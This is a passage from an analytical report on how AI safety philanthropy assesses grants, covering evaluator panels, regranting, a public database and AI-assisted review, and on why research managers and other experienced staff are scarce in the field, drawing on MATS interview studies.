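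Temporary evaluators may choose well among the groups that apply but be unable to start one that the field lacks, so Alexander's choice between "it works" and "it does harm" is too simple. Muehlhauser also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him doubt them, and he wondered whether people with more time would have made the same decisions. A reader suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each group. That would take little time and could prevent mistakes on both sides.

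Alexander has run into the limits of quick assessment in his own grants programme. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the programme received 654 applications and funded 42. It turned down some good ideas because the evaluators could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because there was not enough money.

### How much work does the existing field create?

The ratio of 28 AI safety workers to each grantmaker also suggests that fewer grantmakers might be enough. If half of the estimated 1,400 workers depend on philanthropy and work in organisations of ten people, there are 70 organisations to review. At 60 hours each per year, the reviews would take 4,200 hours, which two or three full-time people could manage. Even if the reviews took five times as long, a dozen people would be enough.

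This calculation leaves out the many rejected applicants and the potential newcomers whom a Coefficient grantmaker wanted to include in the ratio. The British government's alignment fund assessed more than 800 applications to make 60 grants. At ten hours per application, that would take 8,000 hours, nearly twice as long as reviewing all 70 organisations. Another commenter noted that many grants pay individual researchers for short periods, which takes far more assessment per worker than renewing a large charity's grant.

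The sceptic who proposed the ratio replied that many people would count nearly all of humanity as potential AI safety workers. By that measure there could never be enough grantmakers. The Coefficient grantmaker seems right about where the work comes from, but a funder can't use that argument to tell when it has enough staff. It would need to know whether its newest grantmakers are finding better projects than the ones their colleagues already turn down.

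### Twelve temporary evaluators and $34 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who was an evaluator in 2021 and again in 2024, describes it from the inside. By the account in Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, it works like this:

1. An organisation fills in an application, which goes to a group of trusted people with small budgets of their own, called speculators.
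2. A speculator can pay the organisation early. In 2024 an early grant of at least $10,000 guaranteed a place in the main round.
3. Twelve evaluators read the applications and estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. They discuss their estimates in three or four meetings of three hours each.
4. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, decides how much money each evaluator will control.
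5. Software takes the evaluators in turn and gives each one's next $1,000 to the organisation where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good, taking account of earlier payments. This continues until the money runs out.

For example, an evaluator with $300,000 might value the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points a dollar and anything beyond that at 2. The same evaluator might value up to $500,000 for group B at 6 points a dollar. Group A then gets $100,000 and group B gets $200,000. If another evaluator has already given group A $100,000, group B gets the whole $300,000. A group can therefore get a large grant from one enthusiastic evaluator, even if all the others are lukewarm.

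The evaluators work fast. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications and compared the job to "blitz chess". He read most applications once and looked at some supporting documents. The more promising groups might get a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires evaluators only to skim each application that has received an early grant.

If each of the twelve spends 100 hours, the total is 1,200 hours, or about eight months of full-time work for one person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants from the 2025 round, which took roughly that much evaluation. That looks like far less work per dollar than at Coefficient, where grantmakers average somewhat over $10 million each a year.

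But the 1,200 hours don't include the time of the speculators or the people who run the system. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* advertised a salary of $250,000 to $350,000 for an engineer to maintain the software. Based on the funder bulletin's count of eight staff, the fund has only about $4 million per person, far less than Coefficient. The fund also has to find evaluators again for each round, and Ashkie publicly asked for suggestions for 2026. The process probably saves the time of experienced grantmakers, who are hard to hire, more than it saves labour overall.

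It doesn't save applicants much time either. A round takes six to eight months, while a straightforward Coefficient grant might take two to four. The early grants help, since most organisations receive them within a month of approval.

These early grants also provide a rare check on quick decisions. In 2025 speculators gave seven organisations a total of $590,000 more than the evaluators later recommended. The Center for AI Safety, for example, got an early grant of about $434,000 and a final recommendation of $289,000. The total excess is small compared with the round's $34 million, but it leaves out any early grants to groups the evaluators rejected completely, which would be a bigger disagreement.

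### How much did the evaluators disagree?

The fund divides its evaluators into a main panel of six, a panel of three that gives extra weight to freedom, and a panel of three that gives extra weight to fairness. The table shows how much each panel recommended for seven organisations in 2025. The software also averages everyone's estimates to create an imaginary evaluator.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average evaluator | Total |
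|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |
| Palisade | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Tarbell | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 | $783,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |
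| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

The method makes the differences between the panels look larger than they are. Once one panel has given MIRI over a million dollars, an evaluator on another panel who also likes MIRI has less reason to give it more. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were also on the main panel, so they may have stayed out of that decision. Readers could measure the real disagreement only if the fund published the evaluators' estimates from before the software allocated any money.

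Tallinn's own judgement also mattered a lot. The fund had expected the freedom panel to give away $2 million to $4 million, but the panel ended up with $14 million, or about $4.7 million per evaluator. The main panel had $2.5 million per evaluator, and the fairness panel had $0.6 million. Temporary evaluators can replace a donor's staff, but someone still has to decide which evaluators to trust.

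Four of the five groups Alexander named are in the table. Together they received about $2.8 million, more than half of it as a promise to match other people's donations. The fifth group, Apollo, is not on the published list. The fund therefore agreed with him that most of these groups deserved money, but its grants are too small to show whether each could use another $10 million well.

Mowshowitz sees two main problems with the process. The first is that it favours insiders, because he felt most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or when he could verify excellent work himself. He tried to correct for this but doubted he had done enough. The second is that applicants had learned that asking for more money often got them more. A software change later let evaluators value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at almost nothing, which made inflated requests less useful.

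Other donors can reuse the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants its evaluators would make with more money than Tallinn provided. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a new platform that grew out of the same work. Donors can rely on the platform's evaluators, split the cost of a project with each other and leave at any time. The platform had decided its first round of grants by late November 2026. Sharing assessments means that donors don't each have to investigate the same group, but any mistake spreads to all of them.

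### Giving budgets to outsiders

Regranting gives individuals a budget to give away using their own judgement. The FTX Future Fund tried it on a large scale in 2022, but it existed for only nine months, so there was little time to see how the grants turned out. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, has a longer record.

A Manifund regrantor finds a project or picks one from the site, chooses an amount and usually posts a short explanation. Manifund then handles the payment. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026. In the most recent year, 14 regrantors made 146 grants worth $2 million, averaging about $14,000 each. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group he had asked to apply, and $60,000 to a blogging fellowship he thought existing funders had missed.

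Regrantors already know their field, so they don't have to spend weeks learning whether a project makes sense. The best-documented success is Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training. In late 2023 four regrantors gave its founders $143,200, their first funding. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, credits the grants with bringing the research forward by months, but had just joined Manifund and called these judgements "low-confidence hot takes". Two years later the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended another $276,000 for Timaeus. That is better evidence, though one of the original regrantors had mentored a founder and everyone involved belongs to a small circle.

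Regranting does not yet handle large sums. Last year's regrantors moved about $143,000 each, so it would take about 7,000 of them to give away $1 billion. Bigger budgets would reduce that number, but a researcher with a full-time job could not check many million-dollar grants. Making many small grants would also mean more legal and operating work, which grows with the number of grants regardless of their size, as one commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal pointed out.

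The main risk of regranting is favouritism. For example, two regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed ties to it. Publishing reasons and conflicts of interest lets outsiders object, but usually after the regrantor has decided. Regrantors also don't always look for unknown projects. A quarter of last year's money went to Forethought and Lightcone, which most people in AI safety would already have known.

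### Part-time managers and outside reviewers

The Long-Term Future Fund has long relied on people who assess grants alongside other jobs. This brings in experts who would never become full-time grantmakers, but their other work can delay decisions. The fund's workload also grew quickly. In December 2021, Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, reported large increases in the fund's grants in both 2021 and 2022. The fund took two large institutional grants at the end of 2021, and Bergal expected small donors to be unable to support it in future.

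That dependence soon became a problem. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the fund was so unsure of its income that it put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that met its standard. One applicant apparently had not heard about the hold, and another had received neither a grant nor a rejection. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the fund's taste, criticises its slow replies and lack of structure, and says its newer problem is probably a shortage of money after Open Philanthropy withdrew support.

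An applicant who hears nothing may not be able to tell whether the fund is short of time or money. More managers might have answered faster, but they could not have paid for the grants on hold. The fund's history therefore shows the risk of part-time assessment when a fund lacks a steady income or someone clearly responsible for replying, but it doesn't show that part-time assessors choose badly.

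Outside reviewers are more common in other fields. Government science funders send proposals to specialists, who review them alongside their own jobs. A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal asked why AI safety funders didn't do more of this, but conceded that it may be hard to find AI experts who are independent. Many work for an AI company or want a grant from the same funder.

In autumn 2026 Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures opened a $10 million call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Grants range from $100,000 to $2 million, so the call could support between five and a hundred projects. The application form should take less than an hour. Applications closed on 23 October, and applicants should have a final decision within eight weeks, by mid-December. The call has a panel of outside advisers.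 Advisers can save the staff from learning a new subject, but someone still has to reconcile their opinions and take responsibility for each grant.

### Fewer reviews of the same groups

Funders could also review their grantees less often. Replacing three one-year grants with one three-year grant removes two of the three investigations, and the grantee can hire people without worrying about next year's salaries. Coefficient already does this for some large groups, including Epoch AI. A larger grant could deal with Muehlhauser's problem of groups finding new uses for money soon after a review. For example, a funder might approve $5 million now and another $5 million if the group hires two senior researchers and still has a use for the money.

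With a three-year grant, a funder risks continuing to pay a group that has lost focus or whose plan no longer makes sense, since AI can change a lot in that time. The grantee may also lose the advice that sometimes comes with a renewal. Not every group needs that advice every year, so a funder could save time by reserving it for those that do.

Funders could also pay for results. Mowshowitz mentions rewarding successful projects afterwards, so that people take more risks on unusual research, but he found little enthusiasm for doing it on the necessary scale. Prizes work similarly and let a funder avoid choosing among proposals. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private human spaceflight attracted 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million. But the funder has to define success in advance. Everyone could see whether a spacecraft had reached space, while it is much harder to define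 a prize for making AI safer that nobody can win by solving an easier problem. Researchers without savings would also still need money to start.

Coefficient Giving has recently tried to save time on active grantmaking too. Its *Project Tailwind*, from September 2026, is a public call for founders to take on important problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. Such a call can reach people whom a headhunter would miss, but it also gives staff more applications to read.

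### A public database

Donors who want to fund AI safety often investigate the same groups separately, and the groups answer the same questions repeatedly. Matt Brooks, a software entrepreneur, is building a website to change that. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes plans for a public profile for every organisation, project and independent researcher seeking money. Grantees can add how much cash they have left, and experienced reviewers can recommend their favourites. A donor with $500,000 should be able to quickly find 15 projects that several trusted people like.

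To test the site, its backer paid for a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, which larger funders often find too small to assess. The round could fund 20 grants of the maximum size or 200 of the minimum. Under the terms in Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, three reviewers were to make final decisions by 28 July, and the winners have to post public updates every quarter. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which might reveal people with good judgement whom no funder knows.

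Brooks hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. Success would be better judged by how many winners had no other likely funder, and what they have produced by their second or third update, than by speed alone.

Brooks acknowledges that poor reviews could direct money to harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt people, and that applicants might turn the site into a popularity contest. One reader also worried that reviewers would copy the first few comments or favour famous names. The organisers considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round. All three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, were already Manifund regrantors, so at first the site has widened the pool of applicants more than the pool of reviewers.

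### What AI can do

Mowshowitz used the AI model Claude during the 2024 round and wrote that "it only helps so much". That result is out of date because today's models can do far more. Brooks wants AI to sort incoming applications, keep profiles up to date and warn donors when a good group is running out of money. This could save many hours without letting a model decide who gets a grant.

AI might also help with the decision itself. When Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, collected comments on open questions in grantmaking, one commenter said that AI systems were already superhuman at forecasting. A funder could use one to estimate how likely a group is to hire its team within six months or finish a study on time. Such forecasts would be useful, but they wouldn't cover whether anyone needs the research.

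Some people already let AI go further. In a reply to Brooks, the founder of zooidfund said the experiment lets AI agents find, assess and donate to humanitarian campaigns. Paying a stranger's medical bill is a very different decision from backing a research agenda for three years, but the experiment could show how people try to fool an automated donor.

AI assessment has weaknesses that more computing power may not fix. Applicants can use the same models to write what the assessor seems to reward. If all funders rely on similar models, they may all reject the same good project. Models can increasingly check whether an applicant's code or mathematics is correct, but funders cannot easily use them to find out what a former colleague would say only in private.

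Funders could cheaply test how well a model chooses grants. They could give it old applications, with the names and later results removed, and compare its choices with those of the human evaluators and with what the projects achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would be well placed to do this because its evaluators already express their judgements as numbers. The projects would have to be too obscure for the model to have read about them.

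### Why some people want more independent funders

By the funder bulletin's estimates, Coefficient will provide about $1 billion of the field's $1.8 billion in 2026, or 56%. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that many organisations got around 80% of their budget from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor. If a funder this large overlooks a kind of work, the whole field can end up neglecting it.

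Good Ventures had by then stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can be conscious, and groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear thinking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gave a total of $2.9 million to two of these rationalist-linked groups, MIRI and Lightcone, and Manifund's regrantors gave Lightcone another $135,000. This is good evidence that separate funders make different choices, though it doesn't show who was right.

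Coefficient has encouraged other donors to fund what it can't. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar Good Ventures would spend on AI safety. Some of the limits on what it can fund are legal. A private foundation can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to fund lobbying, while an individual can do both.

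Critics also want Coefficient to explain itself more. *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between Chen and Lightcone's Oliver Habryka, includes the complaint that Coefficient's staff used to publish their ideas and have completely stopped. That is an exaggeration, since Coefficient still publishes reviews and its staff still debate their work online. Habryka also runs a group that lost Good Ventures' support, which may influence his view. But grantees who depend on one funder will often withhold criticism, which makes published reasoning more valuable.

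Separate funders may still have the same ties to AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to these companies and that other people should lead the opposition to them. A crash in AI shares would also hurt many of the funders at once. Another commenter on Chen's questions reported that Claude estimated a 10% chance of a drastic fall in the value of the leading AI companies within two years, though the commenter would have guessed higher.

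Having more independent funders makes a harmful project more likely to get funded, even when each funder's judgement is good. Suppose ten funders decide separately, and each has a 30% chance of approving an unusual but excellent project and a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful one. The excellent project then has a 97% chance of finding at least one backer, and the harmful project has a 40% chance. Funders can reduce the harmful project's chance by warning each other about serious dangers, as long as they don't also copy each other's opinions about which research is promising.

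## Why are research managers and other experienced managers hard to find?

Employers in AI safety say they struggle to find people who can manage researchers, even though junior researchers apply in large numbers. Most of the public evidence comes from MATS, a research fellowship that employs research managers, trains researchers for other employers, and has twice interviewed those employers about the staff they need.

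### A research manager's week

Each MATS fellow has a mentor, who supervises the research, and a research manager. A former product manager in financial services who joined MATS's London office at the start of 2025 describes the research manager's role in *About my Job*.

A research manager meets each fellow for about half an hour a week. They go over the fellow's progress and wellbeing, look for flaws in the next experiment, set goals and work out what to ask the mentor. The manager spends roughly another hour a week on each fellow, though this varies a lot. They might comment on a draft paper, help with a job application or sort out an expense claim. The manager may also turn meeting notes into a short progress report for the mentor, so that mentor and fellow can spend their own meetings on research.

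Research managers have to criticise as well as encourage. The London manager found it hard to push back, but thought that too much support and too little criticism early on could leave a fellow running uninformative experiments. Managers also have to adapt to what each fellow needs. In a MATS recruitment post, Jeffrey Heninger, a research manager who used to work in plasma physics, explains that some fellows want to discuss technical details, some want help with scheduling and others want to talk about how hard they are finding the programme. Avery Griffin, a former research manager, had to work out in a 30-minute conversation what a fellow was worried about but not saying.

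A research manager at MATS has about six fellows and spends an hour and a half a week on each. That takes about nine hours, and much of the rest of the week goes on running MATS. The London manager planned events, set up a catering system and looked for new offices. After a promotion, the manager also supervised other research managers, and direct work with fellows took up less than half the week. MATS's advertisement for the more senior post, *Senior Research Manager*, lists weekly meetings with each research manager and responsibility for figures on fellows' feedback and milestones. The London manager thought some of the internal projects might do more good than the work with fellows. Still, if research managers are as scarce as MATS believes, it could get more out of each one by giving tasks such as catering to someone else.

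MATS fellows estimate that having a research manager helps them get 18% more done, on average. By that estimate, a manager with six fellows adds slightly more than one fellow's work. Daniel Filan, the senior research manager who made this calculation, called the numbers plausible but not obviously right. Fellows can only guess what they would have done without help, and they may be generous to a manager they like. Even if the true figure were well below 18%, a research manager could be a better use of MATS's money than another fellow, who would also need a mentor.

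### How the job differs from supervision and operations

Suppose a fellow's experiment keeps giving results that make no sense. The mentor, a senior researcher, decides whether the method is wrong and what to try next. The research manager notices that the fellow has been stuck for three weeks without telling the mentor, and gets the two of them to talk. Operations staff make sure the fellow has a desk, a stipend and enough computing time.

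Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks effective altruists have confused matters by calling almost everything except research "operations". On Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, he compared research managers to technical program managers at software companies, who may not write much code but have to understand what the engineers are doing. Most of MATS's research managers have some academic research experience, while its operations staff have mostly worked in operations at other companies.

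Research management does not require a long career. In its October 2026 advertisement, *Research Manager*, MATS asks for a degree or equivalent experience, and two to five years in some mixture of research, policy, mentoring and managing people or projects. It offers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. A senior research manager can earn up to $200,000 in Berkeley or £150,000 in London. The Berkeley range for research managers is somewhat below what Coefficient Giving offered its most junior grantmakers in May 2026.

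### What employers told MATS in 2024

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the first MATS study, began as a check on the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. They concluded that the claim was partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations that wanted more leaders, and that even there people skills often mattered more than research ideas.

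One classification divides people who work on technical safety into three types. It is meant as a rough guide, since experienced researchers often fit more than one.

| Type | What they are good at | Who wanted them in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Developing new ideas that link theory with experiments | Universities, to some extent; few other employers |
| Iterator | Running experiments quickly and learning from the results | AI companies, universities and organisations with fewer than 10 staff |
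| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, with enough technical knowledge to follow the research | Organisations with 10 to 30 staff |

Organisations seemed to develop a strong need for Amplifiers as they approached 20 full-time staff. Smaller ones usually had little money, and their founders could manage a few colleagues themselves. If each researcher needs an hour and a half of a manager's time a week, as at MATS, a founder would spend seven and a half hours a week managing five researchers. Managing 20 would take 30 hours, leaving little time for research or fundraising.

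A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, objected that the study underrated managers at AI companies. The team considered a manager its most important hire at the time and had struggled to fill the post. It wanted someone with research or engineering experience who enjoyed managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's research.

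The objection is compatible with the study's ranking. Many interviewees said things like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage ...". An employer that wants five researchers for every manager will have more research vacancies, but may be unable to fill them until it finds managers. In reply to the Anthropic researcher, yams estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators and deserves credit for about half of their output. By that estimate, a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 researchers, if the organisation can find and pay the researchers and could not have hired them otherwise.

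### What had changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and did all the analysis. He concentrated on technical work but also covered policy, where employers wanted people with experience inside government.

Technical organisations said they had too few senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can only mentor so many juniors before the mentoring suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore chose people who needed very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own direction.

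Employers also relied heavily on references. They considered having worked with a candidate the best evidence, followed by a recommendation from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is understandable if a bad hire would take up a scarce supervisor's time, but it favours people who have already worked with somebody in the field. An excellent manager from a drug company probably won't have a reference from anyone in the field.

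Some larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal limits on the number of posts prevented it. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas and increasingly needed software engineers to implement them. Changing the company's Gemini model to make it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else, so even an obvious improvement takes a lot of work. Shah did not mention managers when Wiblin asked which roles were hardest to fill, perhaps because a large company can more easily promote managers from among its own staff.

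### What the interviews can show

The interviews show how employers explain their decisions, but not how big the shortage is. Neither study reports how many management jobs were vacant, how long they had been open, what they paid or how many interviewees made each point. MATS chose the interviewees, and its donors want to relieve staff shortages, so it has some interest in finding shortages. Even so, the first study found that fellowships, including MATS, were attracting too many inexperienced Connectors and that people often learn management best in ordinary jobs, both inconvenient conclusions for MATS.

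Existing employers are also a poor source of information about people who might start something new. One reader said that asking employers how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

Nobody has checked the first study's forecasts. When a reader of the second study asked how they had held up, its author said MATS had not expressly assessed them, but thought they were "directionally correct". The forecasts would be hard to check because interviewees in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later. The second study's predictions are firmer. For example, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS could test this by asking the same organisations in late 2027 whom they had hired.

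### Why more newcomers do not quickly create more supervisors

A field can attract many newcomers and still lack people to supervise them. In an invented example, a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and all 300 junior places are full. A junior takes five years to become a senior, so 60 do so each year. Half of those 60 leave the field or don't want to supervise anyone, and 10 of the existing seniors leave too.

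The field gains 20 supervisors that year, for a total of 120, and can now employ 360 juniors. It already has 240, which leaves 120 openings. If training programmes produce 300 graduates, 180 will not find a place. If the programmes double in size, there will still be 120 openings, and 480 graduates will not find a place. Employers might choose better people from the larger group, and some of those might become seniors sooner, but this would take years to make much difference.

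Hiring 20 experienced supervisors from other fields would immediately create 60 more openings. Research managers could also help by taking over enough work for each senior to supervise four juniors. The field would then have 480 places, 120 more than before, and the number of openings would double to 240. But at six juniors per research manager, the field would need 80 research managers. To be clearly worth the money, they would also have to improve the work of the 360 juniors who would have had places without them.

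The field seems to attract newcomers faster than it employs them. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many applications but only about twice as many researchers. Some of the extra applications probably come from people who apply repeatedly or are not good enough, so the gap overstates how much talent the field wastes.

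According to Kidd, applications from would-be mentors were growing even faster, at 2.2-fold a year, which is harder to reconcile with a shortage of supervisors. He told Haimes that at least 100 people, maybe 150, had been good enough to mentor at MATS but had not got a place, and that he had passed their names to other programmes. Yet he still considers mentorship the field's main bottleneck. One explanation is that guiding a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. If so, some of these people might agree to supervise an employee part-time at an organisation that has the money but not the senior staff.

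Some critics doubt that more management would make AI safer. One, replying to *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem, because they tend to switch to an easier one that doesn't matter. The critic thought this had happened at MATS, which they also called the best-run organisation they had come across. A good manager helps a team finish whatever it has chosen to do, so the value of hiring one depends heavily on whether the team chose sensibly.

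### Why not hire managers from other fields?

The first MATS study found that management skills were abundant outside AI safety and that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers who knew little about the field. It also found that too few such people were entering the field and too few researchers were moving into management. If management skills are common, something other than a lack of them must be causing the shortage.

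Employers may need technical judgement more than management skill. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025), Chris Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One had been a MATS fellow and then an AI safety researcher before becoming a research manager. The other had a business degree and had managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. Clay thought many employers would choose the researcher because a research fellowship looks like proof of commitment.

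An experienced hiring manager replied that they would also choose the researcher, but for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but could not give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed. They had once taught maths to non-technical staff at an organisation connected with effective altruism, and every student had dropped out.

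This is a good reason to prefer the researcher when the job involves choosing between research projects. But many managers in other fields have technical backgrounds. The London research manager had studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years managing software products. The hiring manager also said the solution was to find better applicants than Clay's two.

Employers disagree about how much research judgement a manager needs. Several growing organisations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research ideas tended to be worse at compromise. They mainly looked for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety, because their existing leaders could provide the ideas. MATS warns in its recruitment post that being friendly and supportive is not enough without technical knowledge, but its London manager could often help by asking about priorities and uncertainties without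 understanding a project in depth.

Splitting the job between two people would make it easier to fill. Google DeepMind has separate people managers and research leads, according to yams, so nobody has to be excellent at both. A small organisation may not be able to afford two salaries, but it could ask its founder to set priorities and hire somebody else to make sure the work gets done.

Employers may also fail to recognise good outsiders. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders or recruiters. Three organisations said they had trouble judging experience from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests and a work trial. A public health worker with more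 than 20 years' experience said several people had told them that government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

Employers had some reason to be careful. One found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well. The professionals' accounts also leave out how good they were at the job. Most of them came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, which probably attracted people with complaints. But a strong candidate is likely to accept another offer before an eight-month hiring process ends.

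Pay probably reduces the number of experienced candidates, but it is unclear by how much. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and others knew people who could not afford to do the same. One employer still received 670 applications for a single job, so the pay was high enough to attract many applicants. It may not have been enough to attract the best people, such as a senior manager with children and a large mortgage.

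Kidd puts more emphasis on status. He says AI safety researchers get more respect than people who build and run organisations, and often more money and better access to offices and advisers. Members of his operations team have mentioned their job and seen people look disappointed. Others doubt this is a big problem. One person who replied to Kidd thought that founding an organisation already carried high status, at least once it had some momentum. The hiring manager who answered Clay thought leadership and strategy might be the most respected work in the field. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he has spent years building and running an organisation.

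MATS hires only 2–3% of applicants for operations jobs, so low status does not seem to stop people applying for them. It is more likely to deter researchers who would make good managers. They already have the technical knowledge, but they would have to give up work that their friends admire. Funders have the same problem recruiting grantmakers.

The shortage therefore seems to be partly real and partly created by employers. People who combine management experience with technical knowledge, familiarity with AI safety and a willingness to accept nonprofit pay will inevitably be much rarer than good managers in general. But employers make them rarer by treating previous contact with the field as proof of ability and by asking one person to do two jobs. A technically trained manager with 15 years' experience elsewhere can probably learn enough about the field to be useful in months, whereas a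 committed junior may need years to learn how to run a team, and needs supervision in the meantime. For jobs that mainly involve people and deadlines, the manager from outside the field usually looks like the better choice.

### Heads of operations, chiefs of staff and leaders

A head of operations is responsible for things such as contracts, budgets, recruitment and offices. Like a chief of staff, a good one can free enough of other people's time for an organization to take on several more researchers.

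The evidence about these posts is thin. A spring 2026 review of the field's staffing needs relied on unpublished data, five interviews with senior operations professionals and conversations with other people in AI safety. The reviewer concluded that employers faced much the same choice as funders, between committed juniors and experienced people who cared less about AI risk. The organisers of a new training programme for non-research staff similarly said that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer met the basic requirements.

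One hiring manager in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, by contrast, routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. The jobs may have differed, but the standards also differed, because the organisers required strong commitment and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. An employer willing to teach newcomers about the field can consider far more people.

How much a newcomer must know about AI safety depends on the job. An accountant can prepare a budget without an opinion on alignment, but somebody who designs a fellowship has to know which skills employers need and which mentors are good. An organisation that requires the same knowledge for both jobs will make it needlessly hard to find an accountant. Some employers also combine several leftover tasks into one post, which makes it harder for specialists to recognise a job they could do.

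There is even less evidence about chief executives and founders. Clay cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who considered leadership one of the most valuable skills to recruit for, but the survey covered the whole movement, not just AI safety. Counting vacancies may also understate the shortage. When a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of duty, so the job is never advertised, even if the researcher is a poor manager and the organisation has lost some of its research.

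Founder roles are not advertised, because the organisations do not exist yet. Kidd thinks the field needs many more founders and that established organisations and funders should do more to help them. One sceptic advised people to get experience in AI safety before founding anything, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked whether Apollo had one when it started, but one counterexample would not show that inexperienced founders usually do well. A list of the organisations founded since 2020, with their founders' backgrounds and what happened to each organisation, would be much more useful than individual examples.

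### Do AI tools make junior staff less useful?

Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS in late 2025 that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. They increasingly gave AI agents whole features to build. Senior engineers got much more out of the tools because they could spot bad designs and tell the AI what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

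Employers expected to need fewer junior staff for technical tasks within two to five years. They expected to have more use for people who could choose good research questions, check AI's work and deal with other people. Research managers and other Amplifiers fit part of this description, and employers already wanted more of them.

The people who would be doing the hiring made these predictions, but the predictions may not hold. AI tools have improved much since then, and junior staff no longer have to catch as many of the tools' mistakes. AI may also get better at choosing experiments, which would make experienced researchers' judgement less scarce too. Shah's team still wanted more software engineers in December 2025, so better coding tools had not removed its need for people who could get changes into a product.

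AI could either raise or lower the number of juniors each senior supervises. A junior who can ask an AI model why an experiment crashed needs less of a senior's time, so the senior may have time to supervise more people. But the senior may prefer to spend that time directing AI agents, which, unlike juniors, don't need career advice and won't leave for another employer. In the invented field above, if each senior took one junior instead of three, far fewer people would be ready for senior roles five years later. This would matter less if AI could do the senior work by then.

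Employers also have a reason to leave training to others. An organisation that spends two years teaching a junior may lose them to an AI company that pays much more, while one that hires only experienced people doesn't have to spend that time. If most organisations hire only experienced people, all of them will find it harder to hire supervisors later, even though each was trying to make good use of the few supervisors it had.

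## What do AI policy jobs demand, and where do their staff come from?

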